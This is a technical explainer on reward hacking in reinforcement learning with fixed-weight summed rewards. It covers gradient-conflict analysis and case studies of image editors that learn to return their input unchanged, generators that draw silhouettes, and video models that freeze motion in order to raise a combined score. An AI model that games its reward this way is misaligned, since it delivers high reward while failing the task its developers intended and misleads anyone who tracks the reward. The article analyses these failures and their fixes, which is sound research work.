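# Reward hacking in multi-objective reinforcement learning with fixed reward weights

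## How several criteria are added into one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A single score rarely covers everything that developers want. For example, someone training a language model on mathematics problems may want answers that are both correct and short, and someone training an image editor may want the requested change to appear while the rest of the picture stays the same. Developers commonly score each criterion separately, multiply each score by a weight chosen before training, and add the results into one number, which training then increases. That total can rise because an easy criterion improves while a harder one, which the developers may care about more, gets worse. This is a form of reward hacking, and it can occur even when every score measures something worth having.

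### Policies, rewards and gradients

A language model may give two different answers to the same prompt because it assigns a probability to every possible output and samples from them. In reinforcement learning, a probability distribution over outputs given an input is called a policy. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes language models this way, and image and video generators also fit the description, with a finished picture or clip as the output. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which are usually written as θ.

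A reward is a function that takes an input and an output and returns a number. It can be a program that compares an answer with the known solution, or a second model trained to predict human ratings. Because outputs vary from sample to sample, training maximizes the expected reward, J(θ), the average reward over the training prompts and the outputs the policy produces for them.

The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J would change if each parameter moved a little. As a vector it points in the direction in which J rises fastest, so training takes a small step that way, measures again, and takes another. The difficulty is that the reward program is usually a black box, with no slope to compute. Policy gradient methods get round this with an identity. J is a sum over outputs of probability times reward, and the gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of its logarithm,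 so

∇J = average over sampled outputs y of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the change to the parameters that would make output y more probable. Training therefore samples some outputs, works out for each one the change that would favour it, and adds these changes up in proportion to reward. Nothing in the calculation looks inside the reward.

Raw rewards make a noisy signal. If every output scores between 90 and 100, the formula pushes all of them up, and the useful information sits in small differences. Practical methods therefore replace the reward with an advantage, a measure of how much better an output scored than some comparison. The method behind most of the cases of multi-reward failure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second trained model, typically about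 as large as the policy, to estimate the comparison level. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 of them in the original experiments) and compares each with its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. For tasks where an output either succeeds or fails, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the update as two sums, one over the successes and one over the failures, with each output's ∇log π multiplied by its advantage.

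Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. In a group of two, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also makes advantages larger on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the rewards for those questions vary little. Some variants omit the division for reasons like this. Practical versions of GRPO also limit how far one update can move the policy and penalize drift from a reference model, but the derivations below omit both.

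### The weighted sum

Scalarisation means turning several component rewards, one per criterion, into a single number. A weighted sum is the simplest way to do it:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

With fixed weights, the w's stay the same throughout training. Li and colleagues write the standard multi-objective version of training on human feedback in this form. *GDPO* (2026) describes the usual practice with GRPO as summing all the rewards and applying the advantage formula to the total.

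Expectation is linear, so the expected value of R is the weighted sum of the components' expected values, and its gradient is the weighted sum of their gradients. The policy follows this combined gradient, and R alone doesn't show which component caused an increase. The numerator of GRPO's advantage is likewise the weighted sum of the components' deviations from their group means, so a component whose scores vary more within the group has more influence than its weight suggests.

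Suppose a model writes four answers to one question. Each answer earns one point if it is correct and one point if it is short, and these points are added to give its reward.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |

Answer A is correct, but the update lowers its probability by exactly as much as it lowers those of the wrong answers B and C. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever other rewards are added to correctness. On balance, this group still favours correctness, because D is also correct and its advantage is three times as large in magnitude. Whether a component gains or loses depends on the gradients of the whole update.

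### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: a proxy, which training uses, and the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

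In words, moving from π to π′ looks like progress on the proxy and is a step backwards in truth.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, and in one version its reward is a weighted sum with badly chosen weights. The robot earns one point per room, while the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns two points and is worth 2.5 to the owner, whereas cleaning only the kitchen earns one point and is worth 3. The robot's reward and the owner's values rank these two options in opposite order, so the pair is hackable. If the kitchen were worth 2, equal weights would still be slightly wrong but would do no harm, because any choice of rooms that earned more points would also be worth more to the owner.

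That tolerance depends on the robot having a short list of all-or-nothing plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may mix actions with any probabilities, as language models do, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. By that standard almost any weighted sum is hackable, because almost none ranks every policy exactly as its designers would. This means only that there are two policies for which the worse one gets the higher reward. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues state explicitly that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

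A training run counts as reward hacking only if the training reward went up while the intended objective got worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a chosen base policy as the explicit starting point, and counts a run as reward hacking when the trained policy earns less true reward than that policy.

### How a step that raises the sum can lower a component

Take two component rewards and call the gradients of their expected values g₁ and g₂. Training on the weighted sum moves the parameters a small distance ε along

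g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

For a small enough step, the change in any component is ε times the dot product of that component's gradient with g. (The dot product of two vectors is positive when they point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart.) The expected value of r₂ therefore changes by

ε [ w₁(g₁·g₂) + w₂|g₂|² ]

where |g₂| is the length of g₂. The second term can never be negative: it is the progress that r₂ makes under its own influence. The first term is what r₁ does to r₂ in passing. Component 2 falls when the bracket is negative, which requires g₁·g₂ to be negative and the first term to outweigh the second. Meanwhile R itself changes by ε|g|², which is positive unless g is zero. The curve that developers watch during training goes up all the same.

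We call a policy change g a shortcut ascent direction if it raises the weighted sum but lowers at least one component reward that the designers care about.

In earlier work on training one network for several tasks, *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which is half of the condition. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses the same test in robotics, where a controller may earn reward for the task and also for smooth or economical movement. Yu and colleagues stress that conflict alone does no damage, and that problems arise when one of the conflicting gradients is also much longer than the other. The bracket above shows why, since it is negative only if the part of w₁g₁ that points against g₂ is longer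 than w₂g₂.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of r₁ and r₂ are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Then g₁·g₂ = −4, |g₁|² = 16 and |g₂|² = 2. With equal weights of 0.5, the step is g = (1.5, 0.5). Per unit of step size, r₁ changes by +6 and r₂ by −1, so the weighted sum rises by 2.5. This step is a shortcut ascent direction, even though the two weights are equal.

Some other weights avoid this. If the two weights add up to 1, r₂ rises only when 2w₂ > 4(1 − w₂), which means w₂ is above 2/3, and r₁ rises only when 16(1 − w₂) > 4w₂, which means w₂ is below 0.8. Both components therefore improve only if w₂ is between 2/3 and 0.8, for example at 0.7.

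If g₁ doubles to (8, 0) later in training and nothing else changes, the same calculation gives a safe range between 0.8 and 8/9.

| w₂ | r₁, r₂ when g₁ = (4, 0) | r₁, r₂ when g₁ = (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +6.0, −1.0 | +28.0, −3.0 |
| 0.7 | +2.0, +0.2 | +13.6, −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0, +0.8 | +6.4, 0 |
| 0.85 | −1.0, +1.1 | +2.8, +0.5 |

The weight of 0.7 was safe before the change but now lowers r₂. A larger initial weight would not have helped, because the safe ranges before and after the change meet at 0.8 without overlapping. No constant weight improves both components in both periods.

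How much the gradients can change before fixed weights stop improving both components depends on the angle between the gradients. If the cosine of that angle is −κ, with κ > 0, both components rise when the ratio w₂/w₁ lies between κ|g₁|/|g₂| and |g₁|/(κ|g₂|). The top of this range is 1/κ² times the bottom, and both ends move in proportion to |g₁|/|g₂|. In the example κ² is one half, so the top is twice the bottom. Doubling |g₁| therefore raises the bottom to where the top was, and no ratio that worked before still works. The range is wide when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, but it narrows as they approach direct opposition, and a fixed ratio is then unlikely to stay within it for long.

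There is a plain reason to expect the lengths to change. Consider a component that an output either satisfies or doesn't, and let p be the share of outputs that satisfy it. Under the version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of 1 − p, so the successes together carry a weight of p(1 − p), a quantity that *Don't Let Gains FADE* tabulates for several such methods. At p = 0.05 this is 0.0475. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25, more than five times as much, and as p nears 1 it shrinks away again. A criterion that the model rarely meets at first can start with little pull, gain a good deal as the model gets the hang of it, and go quiet once every output complies. The weights in front of the components stay put while all this happens. (The actual length of the gradient depends on more than p, so the figures give the tendency and no more.)

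Fewer studies have measured the angle. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on helpfulness and harmlessness and recorded the two gradients over 100 training steps. Under a plain sum of the gradients, the average cosine fell from 0.69 in the first third of training to 0.52 in the last, so the angle can change within a single run. The two gradients never conflicted, so the plain sum never met the condition for a shortcut, even though helpfulness and harmlessness are a standard example of competing aims. In two other versions, which rebalanced the gradients' lengths whenever they agreed, the cosine fell further, to 0.27 and 0.40, and conflicts appeared in 19% and 12.5% of late updates. These versions also scored higher on both criteria, which suggests that conflict can be a sign that the easy joint improvements have been used up.

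The condition also describes only one small step. Yu and colleagues note that where the reward surface curves sharply, a step of realistic size can gain less on the dominant objective and lose more on the other than the gradients predict. Conflict during training also doesn't determine the final result. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested this with a small network that learned both to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. Across 63 configurations, overall measures of conflict a quarter of the way through training were at best weakly related to the final combined score, and removing progressively more of the conflict left the final trade-off about the same. The experiment used supervised learning, without rewards, but it is still a good reason to use the two-gradient condition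 to explain an observed fall and to be wary of using it to forecast one.

### When a loss is a trade-off and when it is hacking

Sometimes r₂ falls because there is no way to raise r₁ without lowering it. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no achievable alternative improves one component without worsening another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. At a point on the front, as Li and colleagues explain, no small step raises every component at once. In the worked example, a weight of 0.75 would have raised both components at the start, so the loss in r₂ under equal weights was avoidable, which it would not have been on the front.

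Neither situation shows whether the result is hacking. A team may gladly lose half a point of accuracy to halve the length of its model's answers, and if the weighted sum is what the designers want, every fall in r₂ that raises R is worth it. Calling an outcome hacking means claiming that the weights don't reflect what the designers want, and that claim needs support from outside R, such as human judgements, a held-out test, or a stated priority like putting correctness first.

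*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) treats the summed reward as a proxy for a separate true reward that is unknown to training. It defines hacking as occurring when the policy that maximises the sum does worse on the true reward than some other policy that scores lower on the sum. In the simplest case, a policy can give answers that are always short and never correct, or answers that are never short and are correct with probability ρ. An equally weighted sum gives the short answers a reward of 1 and the longer ones an average of ρ, so it favours the short answers whenever ρ is below 1. Suppose the designers' true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. Training produces the short answers whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.05, but this counts as hacking only when ρ is 0.5. In that case the longer answers have a true reward of 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the short ones. When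 ρ is 0.05, the longer answers have a true reward of only 0.045, so the short ones are better.

The example also shows why Pareto optimality doesn't prevent reward hacking. A policy that always gives short, wrong answers is Pareto optimal because no other policy's answers are as short. Some priorities also can't be expressed as a weighted sum. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the example of a strict ordering, where a second objective counts only between options that tie on the first. They also note that, for some shapes of the Pareto front, there can be good compromises that no choice of weights will select.

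A weighted sum can be hacked even when every component reward is accurate. A token counter and an answer checker may both work correctly while the weights set the wrong trade-off between length and correctness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the more familiar case, in which a single reward is faulty. A learned reward compresses what people want into one score, and strong optimisation finds outputs that score well without being good, such as long-winded answers that raters happened to like. The natural repair in that case is a more accurate reward, but more accurate components would not correct badly chosen weights.

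The line between a faulty reward component and a badly chosen weight is not sharp. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) traces many known cases to designers who misjudged how small rewards, or rewards for several objectives, would accumulate. In one example, an agent in a racing game circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. A badly weighted sum is formally a faulty proxy, so the definition from Skalse and colleagues already covers it. The distinction still matters for diagnosis, because an audit that tests each component separately can pass all of them and miss a fault in the weights.

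## Image editing: leaving the picture unchanged

An instruction-based image editor takes a picture and a request, such as "make the car red", and returns a new picture. It should make the requested change and leave everything else alone. An editor can achieve the second aim perfectly by returning the picture untouched. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Trust Your Critic* when they trained an editor on an equally weighted sum of scores for the two aims. Their project, FIRM (Faithful Image Reward Modeling), is a helpful case because they trained the same editor with the same scorer under three reward formulas.

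### The two scores

FIRM gives each edit two grades from 1 to 5, one for execution and one for consistency. For execution, 5 means that every requested change was made correctly, and 1 means that none is visible. For consistency, 5 means that nothing changed except what the instruction required, and the grade falls with more unintended changes, down to 1 for a picture that is almost entirely different. The grader must not lower the execution grade for extra changes or the consistency grade for failing to make the edit. A grader that follows these instructions will therefore give an untouched picture 1 for execution and 5 for consistency.

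The grader is a model that reads both pictures and text. While preparing its training data, Zhao and colleagues noticed that such models are poor at judging an edit directly but good at listing the differences between two pictures. So they had one model describe the differences, then gave that description, the pictures and the instruction to another model that assigned the grades. They used about 370,000 examples produced this way to train FIRM-Edit-8B, an eight-billion-parameter grader. Its grades differed from human grades by an average of 0.53 points on execution and 0.73 on consistency. The execution error was the lowest of all the models they tested, including GPT-5, so an unusually inaccurate grader doesn't explain the reward hacking that followed.

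### Training on the sum

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, a publicly available image editor, for 150 steps with 16 candidate pictures per request. They rescaled both grades to run from 0 to 1 and gave each a weight of 0.5.

They didn't use GRPO. Its update needs the probability of each output, which is easy to compute for text but not for a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. They used DiffusionNFT, a method from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, that avoids those probabilities. It turns each picture's total reward R into a number between 0 and 1:

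q = ½ + ½ · clip((R − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

Here Z is a scaling factor, and clip limits values to the range from −1 to 1. Training then adds noise to the picture and adjusts the model's prediction of how to remove the noise, towards that picture with weight q and away from it with weight 1 − q. The gradient formulas for GRPO don't apply exactly, but the method has the same weakness, because training favours a picture whenever its total is above the group's average, whichever score raised it.

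Trained this way, the editor learned to return pictures almost identical to its input. The table gives its ratings for execution (E) and consistency (C) on two sets of editing requests, GEdit-Bench (out of 10) and ImgEdit (out of 5).

| Training reward | GEdit: follows instruction | GEdit: picture quality | GEdit: overall | ImgEdit: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
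| 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6E + 0.4C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The equal-weight editor has the best picture quality of the four, presumably because an untouched photograph looks fine. Anyone who checked only for visual defects would have ranked it first.

An appendix plots consistency and execution separately over training. Zhao and colleagues interpret the equal-weight curves as showing a model that over-optimises consistency and neglects execution, which they attribute to consistency being much easier to raise. Copying the source picture is also easy for an editor, which receives it as part of its input. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), which introduced the training framework that FIRM uses, notes that editors trained only on example edits also tend to ignore complex instructions and reconstruct the input.

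Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, saw the same behaviour when they trained an editor to place products in advertising scenes. One version of their reward measured how closely the product in the edited picture resembled the product in the original, and the model learned to reproduce its input. Visual similarity rose from 0.873 to 0.954, while a GPT-5.1 rating of aesthetics and instruction following fell from 8.2 to 5.4. They got better results by comparing written descriptions of the product instead of its visual features. An unchanged picture should also score well on that comparison, so the model could still have earned reward by copying. The new reward probably worked better because a good edit can change the lighting and angle while keeping the same description, so copying scores little higher than editing well.

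### Raising the weight on execution

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by raising the weight on execution to 0.6 and lowering the weight on consistency to 0.4. They describe the improvement as slight and report that the shortcut remained. The improvement looks somewhat larger on the GEdit benchmark, where the overall rating rose from 1.06 to 6.51. That recovers most of the loss but is still a full point below the model's rating before any of this training.

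The main text and the appendix disagree about what was still wrong. According to the main text, the new weights didn't prevent copying. According to the appendix, execution partly recovered but the model then gave too little weight to preserving the source. Both can be true if they apply to different requests, as some illustrative scores show. (The scores in the next table are invented; they aren't measurements from the experiment.)

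| Output | E | C | 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.6E + 0.4C | E × (0.6 + 0.4C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched picture | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Imperfect edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Imperfect edit, harder request | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Under equal weights, the untouched picture beats both edits. At 0.6 and 0.4 the first edit wins, 0.46 to 0.40, but the edit on the harder request still loses, 0.34 to 0.40. In general, if execution has weight w and consistency has weight 1 − w, an edit beats the untouched picture only when

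w / (1 − w) > (1 − C) / E

For the harder request the right-hand side is 2, so w has to exceed two thirds. As E gets smaller, the weight needed approaches 1, where the reward no longer penalizes changes to the rest of the picture. With any fixed weight below 1, copying the original picture earns more reward than editing it on some sufficiently hard requests. Raising the weight also reduces the penalty for damaging the rest of the picture on requests the model can already handle.

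This arithmetic explains only part of the collapse. An edit with execution 0.8 and consistency 0.6 earns 0.70 under equal weights, well above the 0.50 for copying, and the starting model's rating of 8.15 suggests that many of its edits were good. Copying should therefore have won only on difficult requests. It may have spread because the model uses the same parameters for every request, so training it to change less on hard requests can make it change less on easy ones too. Editing ability clearly fell, but it is less certain how far the weighted sum itself rose, because Zhao and colleagues report that only their final formula produced a steady rise in reward. This uncertainty matters under a strict definition of reward hacking.

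### Multiplying instead of adding

The replacement is a product, which Zhao and colleagues call Consistency-Modulated Execution:

R = Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × Consistency)

This is a gated reward, in which the secondary score counts only to the extent that the primary one is met. There is a proof for this kind of gate in the case where correct answers are traded off against short ones. The reward expands to 0.6E + 0.4EC, which differs from the second weighted sum only in that execution multiplies the consistency term. An untouched picture earns 0, and both imperfect edits score higher.

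Whether the untouched picture earns exactly zero under the product depends on how the grades are scaled to between 0 and 1. *UniWorld-V2* subtracts the lowest possible score before dividing by the range, so a grade of 1 becomes 0. Dividing by five instead would turn that grade into 0.2, and the untouched picture would earn 0.2.

Training with the product raised the editor's overall rating to 7.84 on GEdit-Bench and 4.42 on ImgEdit, both above the starting model. Since the second sum and the product differ in a single term, the gap between 6.51 and 7.84 is good evidence that the gate caused the higher rating. The improvement over the starting model is much smaller, so the gate mainly prevented a large drop in the rating. Most of that improvement is in picture quality, which rose by 0.34, while instruction following rose by only 0.10.

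The precise figures call for some caution, because results in this area clearly depend on details of the setup besides the formula. When Zhao and colleagues trained the editor with the single-score type of reward from *UniWorld-V2*, its ImgEdit rating fell to 2.75. *UniWorld-V2* reports that the same editor improved from 4.35 to 4.48 with that type of reward, using more than ten times as many training examples. Still, such details can't easily explain the drop from 7.54 to 1.06, since the product worked in the same setup.

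### Black silhouettes

The same project trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate images from text. At first, the model was rewarded only for following the prompt. This worked as intended on detailed prompts, but when a prompt named only a kind of object, the model tended to produce a black shadow of it. The shadow satisfied the prompt because it had the right shape, but it was a poor picture.

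No weighted sum was involved here. The reward left out picture quality altogether, and the remedy was to add it through a matching formula, Quality-Modulated Alignment:

R = Instruction following × (0.4 + 0.6 × Quality)

Zhao and colleagues present both formulas as ways to stop a model from maximising the easiest score while ignoring the real task. The two formulas reverse the weights because the shortcuts exploit different scores. A copied photograph fails on the primary score, so the gate excludes it. A silhouette passes on the primary score, so the secondary score has to lower its reward. A perfect silhouette with no quality still earns 0.4, compared with 0.70 for a picture that scores 0.8 on both.

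Zhao and colleagues report that this reduced the problem, and the trained generator beat the starting model on every benchmark they used. On GenEval, which has mostly short prompts, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.77. These comparisons don't include the version that drew silhouettes, so they don't isolate what the quality term contributed.

### What the product costs

When execution is zero, the editing formula gives no credit for consistency, so a failed edit earns 0 whether it leaves the picture intact or ruins it. If all 16 attempts at a request fail completely, they all score the group's average and training does not favour any of them. A weighted sum would favour the less destructive failures, but it came to favour copying for the same reason.

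The gate works in only one direction. A complete edit that destroys the rest of the picture earns 0.6, while a half-finished edit that preserves everything else earns 0.5. Someone retouching a passport photo might want the opposite order. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat their criteria symmetrically in *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*. Their editor inserts an object from one picture into a scene from another, and its reward is the geometric mean of five scores, each from 1 to 5. They chose the geometric mean so that success on one criterion couldn't make up for complete failure on another. If the model returns the scene without the object, it might get 1 for matching the object, 1 for following the instruction and 5 on the other three criteria. Under an ordinary average it would get 3.4 and beat an edit that scores 3 throughout, but under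 the geometric mean it gets about 2.6 and loses to that edit.

A product also depends heavily on the execution scorer. In the illustrative table, suppose the grader mistakenly gives the untouched picture a 2 for execution instead of a 1. The rescaled score is then 0.25, and because consistency is perfect, so is the reward. This exceeds the 0.23 for the edit on the harder request, so an error of one point on a five-point scale can bring the shortcut back. FIRM's grader is off by about half a point on average, so errors of this size must be fairly common, though the average doesn't show how often they favour untouched pictures. When Zhao and colleagues replaced FIRM's grader with general-purpose models, the editor didn't collapse, but its overall GEdit rating reached only 7.69 and 7.65, and with the larger of the two models its ImgEdit rating fell below the starting point.

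Errors in the consistency score can also encourage copying. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PreserveReward* that existing scorers may miss subtle damage or penalise changes that the instruction asked for. The second error favours an unchanged picture. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, using computer-generated scenes in which every requested recolouring was correct and nothing else had changed. The consistency score should have been a perfect 10, but the score from EditScore, a widely used grader, averaged between 8.3 and 9.2.

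Chen and colleagues also show that a weighted sum can work without a gate. They had a model list the requested changes that were missing and the unrequested changes that were made, and used the two counts as penalties. Summing the raw counts lowered the editor's average rating from 5.21 to 4.35. When they rescaled each count by its mean and spread within the group before summing, the rating rose to 5.88. But the same procedure with two of EditScore's scores instead of the counts gave 3.78, well below the untrained editor's rating, so rescaling did not make up for an unsuitable scorer.

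They also trained an editor with a reward only for avoiding unrequested changes, so copying the input would have earned a perfect score. By about step 170, the editor was producing noise instead, and the model that listed changes flagged no unrequested changes in it.

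## Image and video generators: what a second reward prevents and what it misses

In Zhao and colleagues' project, a picture-quality score helped to prevent black silhouettes, while a consistency score led an image editor to copy its input. In other work on image and video generation, several teams report that adding rewards helped to prevent hacking, while others found that models learned to exploit the combined reward. Both findings can hold because a second reward discourages a shortcut only if the shortcut lowers the second score enough to outweigh the gain elsewhere in the sum.

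### Adding a reward to stop a shortcut

Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a 13.6-billion-parameter video generator trained with GRPO on four rewards. Two came from HPSv3, which predicts how much people will like a single image. The first averaged the scores of all the frames, using the generic prompt "A high-quality image". The second scored the frames against the video's caption and averaged only the best 30%. The third rated motion quality, and the fourth rated how well the video matched its caption. Each reward had a weight of 1, so the two HPSv3 rewards made up half of the total weight.

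Meituan rescaled each reward separately before adding them together, which is called per-reward normalisation. For each prompt, it generated a group of four videos, subtracted the group's mean score from each video's score, and divided the result by that reward's largest standard deviation in any group of the batch.

HPSv3 scores frames one at a time, so its score doesn't depend directly on whether anything moves. A video that repeats one attractive frame scores well, whereas real movement tends to bring some blurred or awkward frames. Meituan reports that training on HPSv3 alone pushed the generator towards still video, and that the motion reward counteracted this while HPSv3 kept improving picture quality. The evidence is a set of sample frames. All four rewards also rose together during training, but this would happen with or without hacking.

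Meituan then compared the finished LongCat-Video model with other generators, using a motion rating that penalised prolonged stillness as well as jitter. Human evaluators preferred its text-to-video motion to that of Wan 2.2, a leading open model. When animating still pictures, it had the lowest motion rating of the four models, at 3.59 out of 5. The finished model evidently doesn't just freeze, but these ratings don't show how much movement the motion reward preserved, because the other models differ from it in much more than their rewards.

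Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared single and combined rewards more directly. They trained the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images from text. One reward was HPS, an earlier predictor of human preference. The other used an object detector, Grounding DINO, to check whether the requested objects appeared. With the detector alone, the smaller model's detection score rose steadily while its scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. With HPS alone, the pictures became garish and matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with both rewards gave smaller and steadier gains.

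For a check from outside the training rewards, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. These are the ratings for the larger model, from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detection | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
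| HPS + object detection | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Each reward on its own made the images less realistic, while the combination improved all three ratings. This is the best evidence here that a second reward can protect against damage from the first. The results for the smaller model are less clear. GPT-4o gave it higher ratings on all three criteria after every kind of training. Even the version trained only on the detector reward gained in aesthetics, although its automatic aesthetic score had fallen. Whether a single reward appears to harm the images therefore depends partly on how they are evaluated.

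The protection may also be temporary. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with PPO, using a second model, the critic, to estimate the final reward from a half-finished image. When the only reward was GenEval, which checks for the right objects in the right numbers and colours, the models often drew the objects correctly but simplified the scene or left out the background. Adding HPS produced fuller scenes, and it reduced and delayed the hacking. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

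A delay could just mean that training was slower. In a separate run, Liang and colleagues gave equal weights to GenEval, HPS and CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached a GenEval score of 0.92 in that run, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. They also found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model works largely by slowing training. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. Comparing runs with and without HPS at equal GenEval scores would test the second reward in the same way. So far, the evidence that HPS helped is a set of sample images, with no independent score.

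### Motion collapse

Video editing is the clearest case of a combined reward going wrong. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a composite of three kinds of score, which measure how well an edit follows the instruction, how well it preserves the source video, and how consistent it is over time. They standardised the scores and added them with weights they don't report. The consistency scores are included because edited videos often flicker, but optimising the composite could also remove movement from the video, an effect the researchers call motion collapse.

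Li and colleagues first tested the composite without training anything. They took edits that eight published editing models had made to 120 videos and created three altered versions of each edit. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and a third repeated the first frame throughout. One of the altered versions got the highest composite score 97% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from picking among the four versions at random. When they removed the temporal-consistency term, the figure fell to 62%, so that term was responsible for most of the bias.

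Temporal consistency depends on how similar neighbouring frames are, and in a frozen clip they are identical. One consistency measure rose from 0.869 for the original edits to a perfect 1.000 for the frozen ones. The scores for following the instruction and preserving the source barely changed, so freezing the video raises the weighted sum at almost any positive weight on consistency. But in a study with 25 human raters, 96% of votes favoured the original over the mildest of the three alterations.

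Li and colleagues then optimised against the composite using UniVideo, a video-editing model. In one experiment they kept the model fixed and adjusted the random noise from which it generates a video. They first improved the appearance scores, then stopped rewarding further gains in appearance, so only temporal consistency could raise the reward. In the second phase, measured motion fell by 55%, from 0.044 to 0.020, while text agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

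In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself, using a method that computes the reward's gradient directly instead of estimating it from samples as GRPO does. Motion fell by 61% on the clips that had real movement to begin with and by 28% across all clips, and text agreement rose again. When they compared the composite with their own reward on the clips with real movement, the result went the same way on every clip and the p-value was 0.016, which implies that there were only six such clips.

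Text agreement isn't an independent check in these experiments, because the composite includes it. Li and colleagues measured motion independently, using optical flow, the distance that each part of the picture moves between frames. Motion collapse differs from the failure in image editing because motion had no score in the composite, whereas execution was one of the two scores in the sum. Motion collapse doesn't fit the definition of a shortcut ascent direction unless some component reward also falls, and adjusting the existing weights can't make up for the missing score.

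The composite does not always reduce motion. Fine-tuning CogVideoX-2b, another video model, with the same composite increased motion by an average of 19% over eight clips. However, a reward from VideoScore, a learned judge of video quality, reduced that model's motion by 42%.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *GraftOOD* that whether adding a motion score helps depends on the score. They trained Wan2.1-1.3B, a small text-to-video model, on the HPSv3 score of the best 30% of frames, a reward much like one of Meituan's four. They used three training methods and measured movement with Dynamic Degree, a benchmark score that uses optical flow. They also recorded a learned motion-quality score from the VideoAlign project, which they did not use in this training.

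| Training method | HPSv3 (the reward) | Dynamic Degree | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

Methods that raised HPSv3 more produced videos with less movement. This is good evidence for the drift towards stillness that Meituan illustrated with sample frames. More surprisingly, the motion-quality score in the last column was highest for the model whose videos moved least. When Fu and colleagues trained on motion quality itself, that score rose and Dynamic Degree fell again. A likely reason is that generated movement often looks distorted, and a still video has no distorted movement to penalize.

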